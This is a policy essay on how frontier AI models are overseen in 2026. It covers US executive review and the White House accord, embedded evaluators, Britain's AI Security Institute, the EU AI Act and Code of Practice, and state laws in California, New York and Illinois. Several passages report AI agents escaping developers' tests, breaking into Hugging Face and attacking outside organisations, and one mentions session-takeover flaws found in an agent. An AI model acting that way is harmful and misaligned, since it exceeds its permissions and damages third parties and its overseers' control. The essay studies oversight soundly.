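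According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), early access under this arrangement could help agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner, but the review will miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. NHTSA's crash ratings are similarly voluntary, but car buyers can look them up.

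The White House said on 1 August that it had finished an AI model evaluation framework, but would not disclose the contents or which companies had agreed to take part. Three days later, officials went through a draft in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

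### Can the government hold back a model anyway?

By then the government had already taken two models off the market without using the framework. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Department of Commerce told Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The department cited its authority over exports. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) describes this as a novel use of that power. The department later let an undisclosed list of organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Forlini reports that officials worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security.

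The government was also involved in OpenAI's next release, but it issued no public order. In late June the company informally agreed to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing" releases based on unspecified criteria. The public record contains one compulsory suspension, of models already on sale, and one negotiated delay. These two cases are weak evidence that the administration does this regularly, though outsiders have no way to count delays that the government negotiates in private.

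The review is still legally voluntary. A developer that declines commits no offence, and De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that a president cannot create a new licensing regime by executive order unless a statute already gives that power. But OpenAI agreed to limit its models two weeks after a competitor lost two of its own in an afternoon, and De Mooy thinks the companies have probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. In the earlier deterrence calculation, a developer that refuses risks a large loss (*L*) and can't estimate its probability (*p*) because it doesn't know what would prompt an order. TechTarget also questions how voluntary the review is for vendors that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts, since they have other reasons to keep officials happy.

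For the largest developers, this looks more like an approval regime run at officials' discretion than a voluntary scheme. A small company with a less capable model and no federal contracts can refuse much more easily. This difference makes some sense as a way to focus on the biggest risks, but nobody has set it out as a rule.

### The cost of secret criteria

Governments have good reason to keep the tests themselves secret, because a developer that knew the hacking tasks could train a model to do badly on them, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pass the emissions test. But officials can keep the tasks secret and still publish the rules that govern the testing. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered a restriction but kept its assessment methods classified.

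Without such rules, a developer cannot predict before an expensive training run whether the government will want to review the result. It also cannot show that officials applied their criteria wrongly. The order caps the review at 30 days, but De Mooy observes that the GPT-5.6 episode left it unclear when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension and what happens when they end. She would make release the default at that point, so that officials who wanted a longer restriction would have to name their legal authority. Customers are also affected. Hospitals and banks that had built on Anthropic's models discovered in June that the government could cut off a supplier without warning.

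Secrecy also favours the companies that are given access to the framework. In August, Nolan (2026) reported that developers outside the largest few were unhappy that it was being kept private. A month later 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it. In their letter (ARI, 2026), they accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, but warned that sharing the framework only with the biggest companies could entrench them. Protect Democracy worries that political donations could influence which companies receive favourable treatment. It offers no proof that this has happened, but the suspicion is hard to dispel while the criteria are secret.

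Other developers and researchers also lose the chance to learn from the results. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments, according to De Mooy.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a one-page accord at the White House. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch there, but neither company signed.

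Each signatory promised four layers of control, according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models don't hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives the reports.

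The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed the first ones with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Promise of September | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
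| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about an audit might count as deception. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also commits the companies only to "aim" to have the board committee meet.

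The auditors are the most substantial part of the accord, but they will start from a weak position. They will assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so weak controls that work as designed would pass. The companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for having any minimum standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and their reports go to the company's own board. The companies also choose their auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment.

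*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the six companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form or had promised to. The accord might still help by giving them a common list of measures and a date, so that journalists can ask in January which companies have hired an auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

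Two of the signatories had already given outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

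OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Having someone work inside a company for months is an improvement on TÜV Rheinland's visits by appointment to the breast-implant maker PIP, because that person is much harder to mislead. METR has also said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It should therefore be under less commercial pressure than the auditors in Gujarat.

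Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but METR has less power. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order changes, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't stop a release, and its access depends on an agreement with the company it is examining. Readers also can't tell whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing fact. It would be a good sign if either company let a damaging report appear and then renewed the arrangement, but it is too early to know whether that will happen.

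### Testing by consent in Britain

Britain has relied on developers' consent for longer. Its AI Security Institute, a state body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and looks for ways around their safeguards. It has no statutory mandate, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to fix one or delay a release.

Leading AI developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but they were slow to provide access. POLITICO reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. By the end of 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its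 safeguards against biological misuse. For that work, OpenAI had given the institute versions of its models with safeguards removed and other non-public material.

Most similar bodies abroad have equally little power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), covers places that regulate AI but have no frontier developer of their own. They found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in the sample could act on what they found, and that only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

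In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but Britain still has no such law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

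Burnham's order of priorities is defensible, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and a British law would have limited power over them. Its weakness is timing, because the institute would keep depending on goodwill while a compact is negotiated. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so any text it agrees on may be vague. A short bill giving the institute a right of access to models sold in Britain would not obviously hinder a compact.

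### Do the promises survive competition?

One argument for voluntary measures is speed. Zuckerberg's accord went from a conversation at a state dinner to the president's signature in about a week, whereas European harmonised standards take years. Developers may also show more to a tester who cannot punish them. When CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found two flaws that together let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time, and OpenAI said that it fixed them within one business day. An adversarial regulator might have got the same result, but probably not as quickly. Nobody yet knows the best way to test these models, which is a reason to try several methods before writing one into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards a self-regulatory standard, but notes that it leaves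 questions of frontier governance open.

Voluntary commitments get more expensive to keep as competition grows. Suppose a company delays a model by a month to finish its safety tests. If its rivals don't wait, it loses customers, and the public gains little because people can use a rival's equally risky model in the meantime. Even a sincere company may then decide that keeping its promise is pointless.

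Two developers have changed their voluntary commitments to account for what competitors might do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Both changes were public, and both may have been honest, but a company cannot change statutory requirements in this way. A kettle maker, for example, must still comply with the Low Voltage Directive if a competitor starts using thinner insulation.

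Developers have also fallen short on smaller promises. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish its safety documentation, saying the release was experimental. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders pushed for faster testing, and that staff warnings about security went unheeded, months before the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

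There is some evidence to the contrary. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House lunch. No law required this costly decision, although the company made it under intense public scrutiny after the break-in.

Many people in the industry doubt that voluntary restraint will last without government help. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published proposals for federal legislation. A binding rule would stop a company from losing customers to rivals that skip safety tests, though it would not improve the tests themselves.

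## What does European law require of general-purpose models, and who checks?

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, regardless of what competitors do.

Most of the Act is product-safety law. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American’s Guide to the EU AI Act*, explain that it sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, bans a few uses and requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, as older laws do for lifts and toys. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, but did not require a conformity assessment, a declaration of conformity or a CE mark for these models.

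### Internal control for high-risk systems

Software that ranks job applicants is a high-risk system under the Act. Its provider must follow the internal control procedure in Article 43 and Annex VI, which involves no outside body and closely resembles the one kettle manufacturers follow. The provider first checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then checks its technical documentation against the rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. After these checks, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

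The provider is also the first to judge whether its system is high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. When AI is a safety component of a product such as a medical device, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law.

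No provider has to do any of this yet, because in 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the main high-risk duties, which are modelled on product law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also gave providers of existing systems until December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. It did not delay the chapter on general-purpose models, which resembles product law least and now applies.

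The heaviest of those duties apply to what the Act calls models with systemic risk. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, enforces them.

| | High-risk system under internal control | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before release | By the provider, following Annex VI | By the provider, with no set procedure in the Act |
| Declaration of conformity | Signed and kept for ten years | None |
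| CE mark | Required | None |
| Notice to authorities | Entry in an EU database | Notification to the Commission |
| Main enforcer | National authorities | AI Office |
| Duties apply from | December 2027 for listed uses | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

### The duties on models

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the Act presumes that a model meets this test once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold.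 A model with half as many weights, trained on the same data, would fall just below it.

Kaminski and Selbst cite a May 2025 count by the research group Epoch AI, which found about 20 models above 10²⁵ operations and one above 10²⁶. The Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a model below the threshold after considering factors such as the model's size, its types of input and output, and its number of users.

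Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model has special characteristics that make it safe, but the Commission decides. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act classifies general-purpose models only as having systemic risk or not, although the rest of the Act adjusts duties to several levels of risk.

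Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model has systemic risk. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

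Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate its model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, record serious incidents, and report them without undue delay. Finally, it must protect the model and the computers that hold it, since a thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards.

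These duties are as general as the safety objectives for kettles, but they don't yet have a harmonised standard to make them specific. Most large developers use a code of practice instead.

### One model under the Code of Practice

The AI Office convened independent experts to draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a Safety and Security chapter that applies only to models with systemic risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the early steps of that chapter.

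A company that has signed the Code and is training a model that will cross the threshold must have a safety framework in place at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. The framework sets points during development at which the company will run quick evaluations, so that it can catch dangerous abilities early. It also divides each risk into tiers, usually by what the model can do. For cyberattacks, a low tier might be explaining known software flaws and a high tier finding and exploiting new ones without human help. The company states which safeguards each tier will require and how it will decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

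The company then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory must examine at least four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how harm could occur, tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk exceeds what the company's framework accepts, the company must not release the model as it stands. It must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.

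Qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, but the Code allows two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the whole process. To show this, the model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the earlier model's, and the company must have no reason to expect new kinds of harm. The second applies if the company searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Companies may need this exception often, because very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

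The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also includes any reports by external evaluators, or a justification for not using such evaluators. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version on time. It doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report before releasing the model.

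After release, the company monitors how people use the model and gives some outside researchers free access to it, including its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. The company must update the Model Report if something seriously undermines the report's argument, such as the discovery of a reliable way around the safeguards. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must review its framework every year.

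The Code's main weakness is that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas a kettle maker can't choose its own limit on leakage current. Two signatories could find the same dangerous ability in their models, follow their own frameworks, and reach opposite decisions on release. The AI Office could argue that one framework was inadequate, but it would have no agreed limit to judge that framework against.

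### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than meeting a harmonised standard would, because it brings no presumption of conformity. Articles 53 and 55 let signatories rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate for this. The Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. A company that does not sign has the same duties, but must use other adequate means to show that it meets them.

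*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) described approved codes as "quasi-equivalent" to harmonised standards. The term fits their purpose, since both turn vague duties into specific steps, but it overstates how much a code can help a company in a dispute with the Commission.

Signing the Code still has practical advantages. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect greater trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

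Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. In May 2026, Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent non-signatory. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, contained no Chinese developers.

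### The Commission's powers and what it has done with them

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers, until its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Those powers cover models that providers placed on the market from August 2025 onwards. Providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini.

The AI Office can first demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The provider must give the evaluators access to the model, including its source code. The Office can then require the provider to comply with its duties or add safeguards, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph notes that the Commission may instead accept a provider's promises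 and make them legally binding, as it does in competition cases.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access or giving false information. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. A company that expected to win many customers by releasing a model a month early might accept that risk. Losing the European market would cost it far more, so an order to withdraw the model is the stronger threat, although the Commission may hesitate to cut off a model that thousands of European businesses use.

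So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. In its guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

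Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described some of the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

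dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn, after the companies' agents attacked outside organisations. In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models if necessary. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used its new powers to evaluate a model, order a change or fine anyone.

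One reason may be a lack of staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Few companies train models of this size, so 36 is not absurdly low, but the AI Omnibus also put the office in charge of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, including the most popular chatbots.

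The AI Office gets outside help from a 60-member Scientific Panel and from employees of AI companies, who can report violations through a secure channel (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Insider reports could matter more for models than for household appliances, because a model's users can't tell whether its developer skipped a test.

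### Is this self-certification?

European law on general-purpose models is close to self-certification in substance. The law imposes the duty, but the provider assesses its own model and can release it without anyone's approval. It is not formally self-certification, because the provider signs no declaration that the model conforms to the law, and the model carries no mark showing customers that the provider has checked it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argues that the most demanding duties rest on providers' "self-declarations". The signatories, who include three non-profits and two members of the European Parliament, want the EU to develop its own means of checking what companies report about their computing power and test results.

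The European regime is more accurately described as supervised self-assessment. A developer that has signed the Code gives the AI Office more information than a kettle maker gives any authority. But the Office has no pass-or-fail test, so it has to judge whether the company's reasoning about risk is good enough, which is closer to supervising a bank than to testing a product. Such supervision depends heavily on the supervisor's skill and willingness to challenge large companies, and both are still largely untested.

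### Does product-safety law suit these models?

Most scholars who have written about this think that product safety law suits general-purpose models badly. Kaminski and Selbst argue that the Act treats AI systems like "elevators or children's toys", with one intended purpose, which general-purpose systems do not have. They also object to the values that come with product law. Product regulators tolerate some harm and correct it through recalls, whereas the usual question under EU fundamental rights law is whether a violation has occurred, not how much damage it did. This second objection applies mainly to high-risk systems such as recruitment software, whose providers themselves certify that the software respects applicants' rights.

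Micklitz and Sartor focus on how hard it is to assess risks in advance, since the same model can help a student write better essays or cheat, and can inform people or mislead them. They conclude that most risks come from particular uses of a model, so the companies that build or use applications have to deal with them. This is convincing for cheating and discrimination, but less so for the four risks that every signatory of the Code must examine. If a model can find new flaws in software, every application built on it may inherit that ability. The developer is also best placed to test for it before anyone else has access.

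Carey's main concern is that the term "systemic risk" is vague. Because the Act does not settle what it covers, developers decide which risks count and how much of each is acceptable. The Code has since narrowed the choice of risks by naming four, but it still largely leaves companies to decide how much of each to accept. Carey also argues that an application built on a model with systemic risk may get little scrutiny of its own unless its use is on the high-risk list. Carey still thinks general-purpose models need regulation.

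Defences of the design are rarer and more qualified. Kaminski and Selbst accept that other EU laws partly justify it, since data protection law, for example, gives people rights that the AI Act does not. Micklitz and Sartor see no alternative to sharing rule-making with industry, which has most of the expertise. Neither argument shows that a model should go through the same conformity assessment as a toy, and the legislators did not require that. They also departed from ordinary product law by giving enforcement to a single European authority. Christoph considers this an advantage over data protection, where 27 national regulators have enforced the same law slowly and inconsistently.

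The model chapter still rests on the product-law assumption that danger begins when a company places its product on the market, which may cause trouble. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. In 2026, agents escaped from their developers' tests and broke into other organisations' computers. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), this raised doubts about whether the Act covers such cases. The Commission can reasonably argue that Article 55 also requires providers to address systemic risks that arise from a model's development. But if a court held that an unreleased model falls outside the definition, Article 55 would not apply to it.

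## What do California, New York and Illinois require, and who checks?

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none requires an official to approve a model before its release. Their laws expressly cover models that a developer uses only internally, which EU law may not. In most other respects, they demand less than EU law does.

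California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Legislators in New York and Illinois copied most of its text, which is archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to register from the same date, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin only in 2028.

California and New York both enacted weaker laws than their legislatures had first passed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the enacted law, SB 53, much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. New York's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety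 Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with California's wording (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The governor signed those amendments on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

### Which developers and risks the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The earlier example of a 200-billion-weight model, trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have systemic risk under EU law but fall far below the states' threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by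 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm adds that the laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states, wherever the developer is based.

As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold gets less accurate because developers can build more capable models without crossing it. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

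The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. A start-up that has raised billions but sells little can train a frontier model without meeting that definition. It must still publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers.

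The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must examine. It also excludes modest harms to people in separate incidents, even if a million people are affected.

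### California's SB 53

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

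When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, though they may lawfully report that none were. Developers can include all this in the system card they already tend to publish with a new model.

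The state receives somewhat more information than the public. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. In its published documents, a company may black out trade secrets and material whose release could endanger security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. It must also keep the originals for five years, but the statute gives the office no right to see them.

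SB 53 therefore relies heavily on employees to reveal what the documents leave out. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

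Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. The ban on false statements does not cover those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### What New York and Illinois changed

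The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps California's ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, and charges large developers for running it. The office can make rules and may consider requiring further disclosures, such as what happened after an incident.

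From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, and the company must renew it every two years. The office checks the company's identity but does not assess whether its model is safe, so filing is not a safety approval. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. New York's law has no whistleblower section.

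The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines parts of the California and New York laws and adds an independent audit. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel in nearly identical words to the Illinois act, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an improvement on California's protections. California's law is arguably stronger, because it also contains the rule on the burden of proof and lets courts award legal fees, neither of which appears in the Illinois act itself.

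| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
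| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### The developer writes the standard

Unlike a kettle maker, which certifies to limits set by others, a large AI developer writes its own framework and is then legally required to follow it. This arrangement makes some sense while there are no agreed limits to impose, and it turns voluntary promises into enforceable ones. But a company's legal obligations depend on how much it chose to promise.

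Suppose two companies each find that their new model could help a biology student make a virus more dangerous. The first company's framework prohibits releasing such a model until an outside team has tried and failed to get around its safeguards. The second company's framework requires whatever safeguards its managers consider appropriate. Both companies release their models without outside testing. The first has broken its framework and can be fined, but the second, whose model is just as dangerous, probably has not broken its own.

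California's attorney general would struggle to act against the second company, because SB 53 requires a description of how a company approaches safeguards, and a vague description meets that requirement. A court might decide that a document is too empty to count as a framework, but only in extreme cases.

New York could object to the vagueness more easily, because its law requires detail. The company could fix that by describing its lax procedure in more detail. The new office might demand more disclosure, but its power to make rules implementing the act probably doesn't let it set a maximum level of risk. Illinois uses California's wording, so an auditor there would most likely find that the second company had substantially complied.

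This gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove precise promises, since each one is a possible violation. The laws also let a company weaken its framework later. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. A law of this type only requires the developer to publish and justify such a change within 30 days, so a developer could apparently loosen its framework, release a model under the new terms and explain itself afterwards.

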